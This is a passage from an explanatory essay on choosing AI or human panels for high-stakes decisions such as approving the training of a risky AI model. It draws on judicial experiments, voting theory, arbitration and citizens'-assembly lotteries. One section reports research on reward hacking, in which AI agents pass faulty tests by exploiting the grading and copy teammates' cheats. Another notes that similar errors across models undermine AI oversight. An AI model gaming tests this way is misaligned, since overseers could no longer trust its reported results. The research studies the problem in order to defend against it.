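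GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was. Sympathy influenced the judges much more than precedent did. Law students in the original experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to take sympathy into account. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

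Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on choice of law, the question of which state's law a court should apply when an event has links to more than one. In the case, as Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes it, someone gives a friend a lift and the friend is injured in a crash. The versions differed in where the crash happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might point to the law of the place where the crash happened, while a standard leaves more room for judgement, for example by pointing to the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

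GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of cases. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case earlier followed it in 52%, close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two states at random. The judges did somewhat better with the rule than with the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Posner and Saran still don't conclude that GPT is the better judge. They explain why in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the first paper for a general audience, which they had Claude write and then lightly edited. If experienced judges are generally better at the job than law students, a model that decides like a student is probably worse than those judges. On this view, the judges' apparent indiscipline is a skill, because they can tell when following precedent would lead to an injustice. The summary suggests that AI could be useful where rules should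 be applied strictly and emotion might cloud a judge's view, but Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

The argument has a gap because the experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, not whether the law would produce an injustice. Two defendants who did the same things arguably deserve the same ruling, even if one makes a better impression. According to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and perhaps those are the same thing. To tell them apart, researchers would need some cases in which the law clearly leads to a bad result and others in which it doesn't, to see whether judges depart from the law mainly in the bad ones. They would also need more judges,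 since the experiment had only 31, or about eight for each of its four versions.

The choice-of-law results are harder to explain as wisdom. Posner discussed both experiments in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Seeking a fair result may be a good reason for a judge to bend the law, but it doesn't justify misreading the facts.

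Posner remains sceptical that AI will displace judges, partly for reasons that have little to do with test scores. He pointed out that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision. Human judges also work in a hierarchy of courts that respond to one another and to political pressure, which would be difficult to copy. And models learn the law from written opinions, which he calls the "official story", so they may learn how judges justify their decisions but not how they reach them. In a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That preference is about who should answer for a decision, since a human coin-flip is no more accurate than a machine's.

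For the training decision, much would depend on how well the mandate was written. Suppose parliament ordered the decision-maker to refuse permission whenever the chance of an escape exceeded one per cent. An AI that behaved as GPT-5 did would apply the limit equally to every company, whereas the nine might relax it for a company they admired. But the law's drafters might not have foreseen a model that was very unlikely to escape but very useful to terrorists. The AI might approve such a model because it met the limit. The nine might refuse it anyway, which would protect people on that occasion, but they would be overriding the law.

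### Judging research proposals

No law lays down which AI safety research is worth doing, so choosing between proposals takes judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make the same choices as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from one to five, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

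Many of these judgements were shaky, so the team built its test from 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and with strong confidence. The team estimated that other researchers, who had not taken part in that person's discussion, would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time and the worst about 41% (guessing would give 50%). The other models all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on more general tests.

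With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of about ten points either way, so a score slightly below chance could be bad luck. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to attribute to luck, but the comparison favoured the humans. When the team posted *TASTE* on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One author accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models had used little computation and no web search, so neither side had given a considered opinion.

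Some of the models' mistakes came from not following the instructions, which told everyone not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did worse than chance on the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. The models were also inconsistent, since swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

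However, the test has no independent measure of which proposal was better. It measures how well a model's choices match those of ten people from two organisations, who agreed with one another only about half the time before they discussed the proposals. A model would lose a mark for picking a proposal they disliked, even if that proposal later led to a breakthrough. The result is a good reason not to let today's models stand in for those researchers, but it is weaker evidence that the models would choose worse research.

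Models do better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (2026) tested AI systems and human experts on research decisions with measurable results, and the best model beat the expert baseline. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In the training decision, this would favour using an AI to design the safety tests and estimate the dangers, and people to decide which dangers matter most.

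### Does a majority judge better than one person?

The federal judges in these experiments decided alone, but the nine panel members would vote. A group can be more accurate than any of its members, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose each judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is more than half, and the judges' errors are independent, meaning one judge's mistake doesn't affect the chance that another makes one. Then the majority of an odd number of judges is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

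If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1% of cases, where the 3 is included because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right in 78.4% of cases. For an odd number n of judges, each right with probability p, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. For nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, this is 90.1%.

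By the theorem, voting helps little when the judges are barely better than chance. Nine independent judges who each followed the law 52% of the time, as the federal judges did, would reach a correct majority only about 55% of the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. Nine judges who were each right 40% of the time would reach a correct majority in about 27% of cases. This could happen to a panel facing a technical question whose intuitive answer is wrong.

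Independence matters at least as much as accuracy. Suppose that nine judges all give the same answer in 60% of cases, perhaps because they rely on the same report, and judge independently in the other 40%. If each judge is right 70% of the time in both kinds of case, their majority is right in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90.1% = 78.0% of cases, slightly less often than the majority of three fully independent judges. Adding members would barely help, because in most cases they would only repeat the shared answer. Even an unlimited number could not raise accuracy above 82%.

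An AI developer can run nine copies of a model cheaply, but copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If nine independent judges each had Fable 5's 60% accuracy on the research proposals, their majority would be right about 73% of the time. Nine copies of Fable 5 would probably be right much less often than that, because they would all give too much weight to the question behind each proposal.

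Condorcet's theorem also does not resolve disagreements about values. If five of the nine members would accept a risk and four would not, the vote shows which view has more support on the panel. It would be evidence that the risk is acceptable only if that question had a correct answer.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that even models from different companies are much less independent than that variety would suggest. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both had guessed blindly among three wrong answers, they would have matched only a third of the time. (The 60% is a share of joint errors, while the figure in the worked example above is a share of all cases.) Models from the same company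 or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they had neither in common.

Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Both papers predate today's strongest models, so the exact figures may have changed, but the likely causes remain. Developers still train on much of the same text and use similar methods. For example, if written opinions give Posner's "official story" and leave out how judges really decide, every model that learned law from those opinions may have the same blind spot.

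Members of human panels can make the same errors too, for different reasons. They may have gone to the same universities, read the same newspapers or worked in the same industry. They usually receive the same briefing, so a mistake in it can mislead every member. They also talk to one another, so a confident chair can spread one person's mistake to the rest of the panel.

The researchers in the *TASTE* study often disagreed, despite having fairly similar backgrounds. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A majority vote is good at cancelling mistakes like these, because different people tend to misread different things. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to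 new situations. A further 21% came from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. These are partly disagreements about values, so more careful reading would not remove them.

Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also stop people from judging independently. In the same study, it helped only when the researchers were confident. Other researchers agreed with a preference 53% of the time on average before discussion and 49% afterwards. For preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. These other researchers had taken no part in the discussion, so the rise can't simply be the result of two people persuading each other. But the groups behind these figures were small, and the confident preferences after discussion were not always about the same proposals as the confident ones before it.

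One remedy is to have panel members deliberate in small, independent groups, which research by Joaquín Navajas and others, cited by Baig and colleagues, found improves collective accuracy. The nine members could meet in three groups of three, each briefed by a different expert, and vote together only after each group had written down its answer. Members could still correct one another's misreadings, but a persuasive member could mislead at most two others before the groups recorded their answers.

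Separating AI models is easier in one respect than separating human panelists, because an operator can stop the models from seeing one another's answers, but this doesn't correct mistakes they learned in training. A human panel can also include someone who has spent thirty years in a different profession, whereas the leading AI models come from only a few developers.

### Acting only when rival models agree

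Bentham's Bulldog proposes acting only when the leading models of three rival companies all agree. The models wouldn't have the same values, so all three would be unlikely to approve a plan that served one company's narrow interests. The proposal may therefore guard against such plans, but shared errors are still a problem. Whether it also protects people from honest mistakes depends on how often the models make the same ones.

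Suppose each of the three models judges correctly 70% of the time whether a new AI model is safe to train, and training is allowed only if all three approve. If their errors are independent, they will all wrongly approve a dangerous model in only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases, but they will also reject most safe models. If the three share a single answer in 60% of cases, as the nine judges did in the earlier example, the rule approves dangerous models far more often.

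| Who must approve | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Two of three, with independent errors | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| All three, with independent errors | 2.7% | 34.3% |
| All three, sharing an answer in 60% of cases | 19.1% | 55.7% |

When three models share errors, requiring all three to approve an application is hardly safer than taking a simple majority of three independent models, and it rejects many more safe applications. It is still safer than relying on one model. A government that feared wrongful approvals much more than wrongful refusals might reasonably adopt this rule, as long as nobody treated the three approvals as independent evidence.

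The three companies are rivals, but they share an interest in permission being granted, because all of them would be applying to train. If each company's model leaned slightly towards granting permission, the three would agree more often than they should, without any collusion for an investigator to find. The most useful check would be to test the models on past cases with known answers before adopting the rule, and count how often they fail on the same ones. Selectors could also add a model from a developer with nothing to gain, or require a human panel's agreement. People and models have different sources of error, so a human panel might add more independence than a fourth AI, even if its members were individually less accurate.

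### Agents that copy one another

The calculation for independent models assumes that each reaches its answer without seeing the others'. But agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, often work in teams and build on one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads in such teams. The cheating studied was reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

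Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests, and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task properly. 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't receive it.

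The cheating spread once agents could see it succeed. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Even when the cheat was labeled "rejected", the record still showed them a way to pass the faulty test. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

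Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents stayed in the same conversation for a new problem. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of those that had not. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

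Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another research team found the reverse, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the results don't show that one company's models are reliably safer. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the figures don't show how often the effect occurs in ordinary use.

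Still, a team of AI agents could easily face the same temptation in the training decision. Suppose nine agents each check part of a company's safety evidence, and one finds wording that gets a weak result past the automated checks. If the others can read its report, nine approvals that look separate might all depend on the same trick. Vaid compares the agents with people, who are also more likely to break a rule after seeing others get away with breaking it. But the experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether a human panel would have resisted better.

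Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't yet label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. For a panel of AI models, it would also be sensible to have each model submit its verdict before it can read the others'. It is not yet known whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

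## How do appointment, election and choice by the parties shape a human panel?

A president, voters, interest groups, or the company and its opponents could choose the nine members of the training panel. Whoever chooses will usually have some idea of how the candidates would vote. Much of the best evidence on how such choices affect a panel comes from arbitration, in which people agree to let private judges settle their dispute and often help pick the judges.

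### Appointment by an executive or a commission

When a president appoints a panel, everyone knows whom to blame for a bad choice. The president can also look for expertise that voters might never notice. But agreement with the president is the easiest quality to select for.

Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, describes a tribunal that decided the boundary between Alaska and Canada, to which the United States and Britain each appointed three members. One of the Americans was a senator famous for his hostility to Britain, another had publicly endorsed the American position, and the third, Elihu Root, was Secretary of War at the time. President Theodore Roosevelt still sent them confidential instructions about the result he wanted. The United States largely won in 1903, after one of the British appointees voted with the three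 Americans.

A commission can limit this power by screening candidates first. In Missouri, for example, a commission gives the governor three names for each vacancy on the state's highest court, and the governor must choose one. But the governor appoints three of the commission's seven members, and the state's lawyers elect another three. Someone could therefore try to influence the court by influencing the commission.

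Candidates also adapt to whoever screens them. Rogers cites research showing that candidates for the World Trade Organization's appeals body learned to hide their views on contentious questions when ambassadors interviewed them. Powerful countries later found it simpler to control that body by blocking new appointments until it could no longer work. A president who disliked the training panel could do the same by leaving its seats empty.

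### Election and nomination by interest groups

Election lets voters choose the panel, and it favors people who are willing to campaign and able to pay for it. Since most voters know little about candidates for a technical post, a few advertisements can strongly influence their votes. While a West Virginia coal company was preparing to appeal against a $50 million verdict, its chief executive spent about $3 million to help a challenger win a seat on the state's highest court. The new judge then voted with the majority to overturn the verdict, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that he should have stayed out of the case. An AI company could afford to spend far more than $3 million on elections for nine seats.

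Another option is to reserve seats for interest groups, as some labour boards do for unions and employers. The groups will choose people who know their concerns and can be relied on to defend them. However, whoever decides which groups get seats holds the real power. Patients who might one day benefit from an AI-designed drug have no organisation to nominate anyone, and a company could pay for a friendly group that claimed to speak for them.

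### Arbitrators whom the parties choose

In a typical three-member arbitration, each side names one arbitrator and those two agree on a chair. *Selecting an Arbitrator in the Age of AI* (Esnou, 2025) reports on a New York event where lawyers said that parties want someone who is competent and hardworking, but also sensitive to their side of the case and able to argue for it persuasively when the tribunal deliberates.

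Some parties choose a sympathetic person and also try to influence them. Rogers describes a Canadian company's claim against the United States, which the United States won. The United States had appointed a former federal judge to hear the case. He later said that he met government officials before he accepted the job, and that they told him the country could lose NAFTA, its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, if it lost the case.

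The arbitrator Jan Paulsson argued against letting each side appoint its own arbitrator in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?* in 2009, and in a much-discussed lecture the next year. He said that arbitration gets its legitimacy from judges both sides trust, and that neither side has much reason to trust a judge its opponent picked. Three arbitrators may decide better than one, and some cases need special knowledge, but the parties could get both advantages by choosing all three jointly or leaving the choice to a neutral institution. He also thought a party that lost two to one would blame the other side's appointee for misleading the chair, and so would find the result less legitimate than a ruling by one arbitrator both sides had chosen.

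As evidence, Paulsson cited two studies of commercial cases in which the losing side's appointee wrote more than 95% of the dissents. If appointment made no difference, each of the three arbitrators would be equally likely to dissent, and that appointee would write about a third of the dissents.

Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, replied that countries have insisted on naming arbitrators since at least 1794, and that losers accept a ruling more readily when they helped to create the tribunal. They also argued that an openly biased arbitrator loses influence over the other two, so a sensible party won't appoint one. They pointed out that 78% of the 150 investment cases in one survey had no dissents, whereas 62% of US Supreme Court decisions had at least one. That comparison favors arbitration, because the Supreme Court mostly chooses hard cases. Paulsson had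 also said that he was concerned with the difficult cases, not the many that end unanimously.

Rogers accepts that the parties' appointees lean towards their own side but thinks this can be useful. Arbitrators who know one another well may agree too quickly, and a member with a reason to resist can make the others consider what they have missed. That could reduce the shared errors that make a majority less reliable. This would work best if both sides' appointees were equally able, because the chair would then hear the strongest case for each side.

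Paulsson suspected that the real reason parties hold on to their appointments is that they don't trust institutions to choose for them. A survey that Rogers cites supports this: 79% of respondents said party appointment increased a party's confidence in the process, and only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions' ability to make good appointments. The Netherlands dropped party appointment from its draft model investment treaty in 2018, as Global Arbitration News' *The Netherlands Draft Model BIT Abandons Party-Appointed Arbitrators* (2018) reported. But Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Call to Remove Unilateral Appointments* found that party appointment was still standard practice seven years after Paulsson's lecture. His proposal depends on finding an institution that both sides trust, and they are least likely to agree on one when their dispute is bitter.

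### Do arbitrators favour the side that appointed them?

Dissents can't show why arbitrators side with the party that chose them. The party may have picked someone who already agreed with it (a selection effect), or the appointment itself may change how the arbitrator sees the case (an affiliation effect).

Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used an experiment on professional arbitrators to test whether being appointed by a party itself creates bias. Each arbitrator read about an invented dispute and said how the parties should divide the arbitration costs. The researchers randomly chose which arbitrators to tell that a party had appointed them. In Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Puig reported that among 266 participants, those who believed a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to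 make the other side pay. Their earlier sympathies can't explain the gap, because no real party had chosen them.

That is a large effect, given that the client was imaginary and paid them nothing. However, arbitrators have a lot of freedom in dividing costs, and they might favour their side less on a question with a clearer legal answer. Rogers adds that filling in a survey is very different from spending two or three years on a case. The experiment also doesn't show what happens in a whole tribunal, where the biases of two appointees might cancel out.

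Puig suggested blind appointments, in which arbitrators don't learn which party chose them. Blind appointments would not change the selection effect, and a reader of the blog pointed out that arbitrators might guess who chose them once they heard the arguments.

Another remedy is to change how a panel combines its members' answers. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 scores that expert judges gave to competitors, some of whom came from the judges' own countries. The judges gave compatriots significantly higher scores, but generally not on panels that discarded the most extreme scores. The training panel could drop its highest and lowest estimates of the danger. This wouldn't work for the final vote, because a yes-or-no question has no extreme answers to discard.

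### Striking and ranking names

List procedures avoid the problem of having an arbitrator proposed by one side. In a comment on Paulsson's post, the arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg described the Netherlands Arbitration Institute's list procedure. The institute sent both parties the same list, with at least three names for a single arbitrator or nine for a panel of three. Each party crossed out anyone it had a major objection to and ranked the rest, without seeing the other's answers. He said the parties' preferences coincided in 70–80% of cases.

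De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, analysed a common version called veto-rank. With an odd number n of candidates, each party strikes (n − 1)/2 names and ranks the other (n + 1)/2. The candidate with the lowest combined rank among those neither party struck wins, and a lottery settles ties. Together the parties can strike at most n − 1 names, so at least one candidate always remains. If both parties strike and rank honestly, neither gets anyone worse than its middle choice, and there is no other candidate whom both would have preferred.

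A party may do better by misstating its preferences. Suppose the company and a campaign group must choose the training panel's chair from five candidates. The company ranks them A, B, C, D, E, and the campaigners rank them B, A, C, D, E. If both are honest, they strike D and E. A's ranks then add up to 1 + 2 = 3, B's to 2 + 1 = 3, and C's to 3 + 3 = 6, so a lottery decides between A and B.

The company can do better by striking B instead of D. If the campaigners remain honest, only A and C are left, with totals of 3 and 5, and the company is certain to get its favourite. But the campaigners may also act strategically.

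| Company strikes | Campaigners strike | Survivors | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and E | D and E | A, B, C | A or B, by lottery |
| B and E | D and E | A, C | A |
| B and E | A and E | C, D | C |
| B and C | A and D | E | E |

In the third row, each side strikes the other's favourite and they end up with C, although both would have preferred either A or B. In the last row, each side expects the other to strike E, so neither does, and they get E, whom both wanted least.

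De Clippel and colleagues proved that when the parties know each other's preferences and act strategically, no procedure in which they answer simultaneously can always avoid such results. They proposed a method called shortlisting, in which one party picks (n + 1)/2 of the names and the other chooses the winner from those. In the example, if the company went first, it would offer A, D and E, and the campaigners would choose A. If the campaigners went first, the chair would be B. Either way, both sides would get at least their second choice. A coin toss can decide who goes first.

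They tested both methods on 158 students at New York University, who earned up to a dollar a round depending on which option won. Under veto-rank, between 26% and 50% of answers were honest, depending on how the two players' preferences differed. With the preferences in the example, 9% of veto-rank rounds and 3% of shortlisting rounds ended with an option that was worse for both players than another available option. Practice didn't reduce the share of such outcomes under veto-rank, which was 6% for students who faced those preferences early in the session and 12% for those who faced them later.

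Shortlisting did hardly any better when the players disagreed about their first and third choices but shared a second choice. When the first player left that compromise off the list, some second players chose an option that was bad for both of them, apparently as punishment. A campaign group that received an insulting shortlist from an AI company might react the same way.

Real parties may also rank arbitrators strategically. De Clippel and colleagues studied public-sector disputes in New Jersey and found 249 instances in which an employer ranked the same two arbitrators in two different cases and neither was chosen in between. The employer reversed their order in about a third of these instances. Some employers may have changed their minds, but those ranking honestly had little new experience with the arbitrators to make them do so.

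### When one side knows the candidates better

The theory assumes that both parties know the candidates. In disputes between American investors and their brokers, the brokerage firms usually know much more. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) examined two decades of these cases in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*. Both parties receive a randomly generated list of arbitrators, and the evidence suggests that firms use their better information to get arbitrators who favour the industry. According to Seru (2023), firms track past rulings and keep "strike lists" of arbitrators.

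Suppose five arbitrators range from very pro-consumer to very pro-broker. If both sides know where each arbitrator stands, each side strikes the two it likes least, and the one in the middle gets the case. But a consumer who strikes two names at random has only a one in ten chance of removing the two most pro-broker arbitrators. In Egan and his co-authors' model, arbitrators respond by competing to look friendly to the industry, because they are paid only if they are selected. Equal rights to strike names can therefore tilt the whole pool of candidates toward the industry, as well as the choice in a single case.

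### Software that recommends arbitrators

Software could give both sides the same information. Esnou describes Jus Connect, a directory from the legal-data company Jus Mundi that uses AI to gather arbitrators' past cases, industries, languages and connections. In December 2025 Jus Mundi was also developing a tool to suggest arbitrators for particular cases. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution, which appoints arbitrators, already had a system that scanned their résumés for expertise and checked their workload and conflicts of interest. Someone in the audience at the New York event asked how to write a résumé that the system would pick up, which suggests that candidates were already adapting to it.

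*Don't rage against the machine*, an essay replying to Paulsson, suggests that AI could remove the "moral hazard" he sees when parties or institutions choose arbitrators, since both have interests of their own. But the software's owner may have interests too. The software also learns from the records available, so it may keep recommending people who already get most of the work. Those records contain little about an arbitrator's patience or independence of mind. Arbitrator Intelligence, a survey tool founded by Rogers, tried to capture such qualities but closed in 2024 for lack of money and customers.

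JAMS, a large American arbitration provider, and Jus Mundi staged a mock hearing on whether to rely on AI in choosing arbitrators. De Palo and Lespérance (2026) reported the arguments in *Who Picks the Arbitrator*. Robert Mahari of Stanford said that well-designed systems could bring discipline to a process that runs on informal networks, if people could audit them and measure whether they improved diversity. Maria Lucia Echandia, a lawyer, worried about software that "corrected" the parties' preferences, because arbitration rests on their consent. Another lawyer, Enrique Molina, asked who would be accountable if a party went to court to challenge an appointment that an algorithm had shaped.

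The mock tribunal concluded that a named person must make the final appointment and be able to overrule the software. It also wanted a published standard for reviewing the software's output, the right to add candidates, records that would stand up to a legal challenge, and written reasons for following a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. The last requirement seems especially useful, because agreeing with the software would be easier than disagreeing if people had to explain only their disagreements.

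The hearing was a debate, so it couldn't test whether software picks better arbitrators. The choice of tribunal was also a problem, because two of its three members worked for the organisers, according to the programme (JAMS's *Who Picks the Arbitrator*). Lespérance was from Jus Mundi, which was building a recommendation tool, and the chair was an arbitrator at JAMS, which earns its revenue from human arbitrators. The tribunal concluded that software should advise and people should decide. That may well be right, but it also suited both organisers.

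### Choosing the nine

A president who wanted the training to go ahead could, without bribing or instructing anyone, appoint nine well-qualified people who already thought the risk acceptable. Fixed, staggered terms would make this harder, because a president would inherit most of the panel. Elections would let the public remove members who ignored its safety, but the company could spend heavily on the campaign. A member facing re-election might also reject a safe model after one frightening news story.

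Choice by the parties has a more basic problem, because the training decision has no natural second party. Arbitrators have authority over the two sides because both agreed to arbitrate. A government could let a campaign group oppose the company, but the group's agreement couldn't bind the millions of people at risk who hadn't agreed to let it represent them.

Suppose the law nevertheless let the company and the campaigners name three members each, and all six voted with their sponsors. The company would need two of the other three votes to win, and so would the campaigners if a refusal also took five votes. Both would put most of their effort into influencing whoever chose those three members. Splitting seats between interest groups would therefore still leave a president, a commission or perhaps a lottery to fill the three most important ones.

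The company and the campaigners could instead choose all nine from a list, which would have 27 names at the Dutch institute's minimum of three per seat. If software picked those 27 from thousands of qualified people, it would rule out far more candidates than the two sides could strike. The software might also run on a model made by the company seeking permission, or by one of its rivals. The law could bar any developer with an interest in the decision from supplying the software, require the full pool of candidates to be published, and let both sides add names the software left out. The campaigners would also need money to research the candidates. Without it, they would be striking names at random, while the company would know whom it wanted to avoid.

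## How does a lottery produce a panel, and whom does it represent?

Drawing the training panel by lot would stop a president, the company or its opponents from picking the nine members. This method, called sortition, is already common for citizens' assemblies. In these assemblies, dozens or hundreds of people hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and usually make recommendations. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, report that organisers used one free website, Panelot, to draw the members of 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

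The simplest lottery would give everyone in the country the same chance of a seat. It would work if everyone agreed to serve, but few people do.

### Letters and volunteers

Organisers therefore work in two stages. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw the panel from the pool of those who say yes. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, put the typical response rate to these invitations at 2% to 5%.

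How organisers invite people depends on a country's records. German municipalities keep their own population registers, so organisers there first draw towns and then residents. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes organisers who split this task into 42 separate draws, by federal state and municipality size. French organisers have dialled random phone numbers instead. Someone without a registered address in Germany or a phone in France may never get an invitation.

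Volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the population. Suppose organisers send 400 letters, half of them to graduates. If 4% of the graduates and 1% of the others say yes, the pool has eight graduates and two non-graduates. A simple random draw of four people from this pool would include no non-graduates a third of the time, although they are half the population.

### Quotas and selection probabilities

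Organisers correct for this with quotas. Let the pool have n people and the panel k seats. For each group g, such as women or people under 30, L(g) is the minimum number of seats and U(g) the maximum. A set P of k volunteers is a valid panel if, for every group g,

L(g) ≤ the number of people in P who belong to g ≤ U(g).

A quota might require a panel of 40 to include between 19 and 21 women. Each person counts towards the quotas for sex, age, education and region at the same time. Even finding out whether any panel meets all the quotas is an NP-complete problem, so a computer can take impractically long to solve large and awkward cases.

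A selection algorithm gives each valid panel P a probability D(P) and then draws one. The selection probability of volunteer i is

π(i) = the sum of D(P) over every valid panel P that includes i.

These probabilities always add up to k, so the average is k/n.

In the example, suppose the panel needs two graduates and two non-graduates. Both non-graduate volunteers are certain to serve, while the eight graduate volunteers share two seats and have a 25% chance each. The graduates' lower chance at this stage offsets the fact that they were four times as likely to volunteer. Everyone who got a letter therefore had the same 1% chance of ending up on the panel, whether they were a graduate (4% × 25%) or a non-graduate (1% × 100%).

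The quota corrects the number of non-graduates on the panel, but it can't ensure that they are typical of non-graduates. The two who said yes may be more confident, or more worried about AI, than the 198 who didn't.

### Raising the lowest chance

When many different panels would meet the quotas, the organisers' choice of algorithm affects which volunteers have a real chance of being selected. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used to rely on an algorithm now known as LEGACY. It added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to lead to a broken quota later. Flanigan and colleagues ran it on ten real pools, and in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%, but the person least likely to be selected had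 a chance of at most 0.03%.

The people who lost out belonged to several overrepresented groups at once, and their chance in the draw was typically less than a hundredth of the average. Volunteering more often can make up for a lower chance in the draw, as it did for the graduates in the example, but not for a gap this large. These people would have to volunteer more than 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average response rate is at least 2%.

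Flanigan and colleagues' own algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest selection probability as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. There may be far too many valid panels to list, so it starts with a few, works out the fairest lottery among them, and adds whichever new panel would improve that lottery most. When no panel would improve it, the lottery is as fair as possible. In the pool of 1,727, everyone's chance was at least 2.6%. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of the average.

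### False answers and public draws

Volunteers report their own traits, and some lie. If one of the eight graduates claims to have no degree, three people compete for the two non-graduate seats. The liar's chance of selection rises from 25% to 67%, and each real non-graduate's falls from 100% to 67%.

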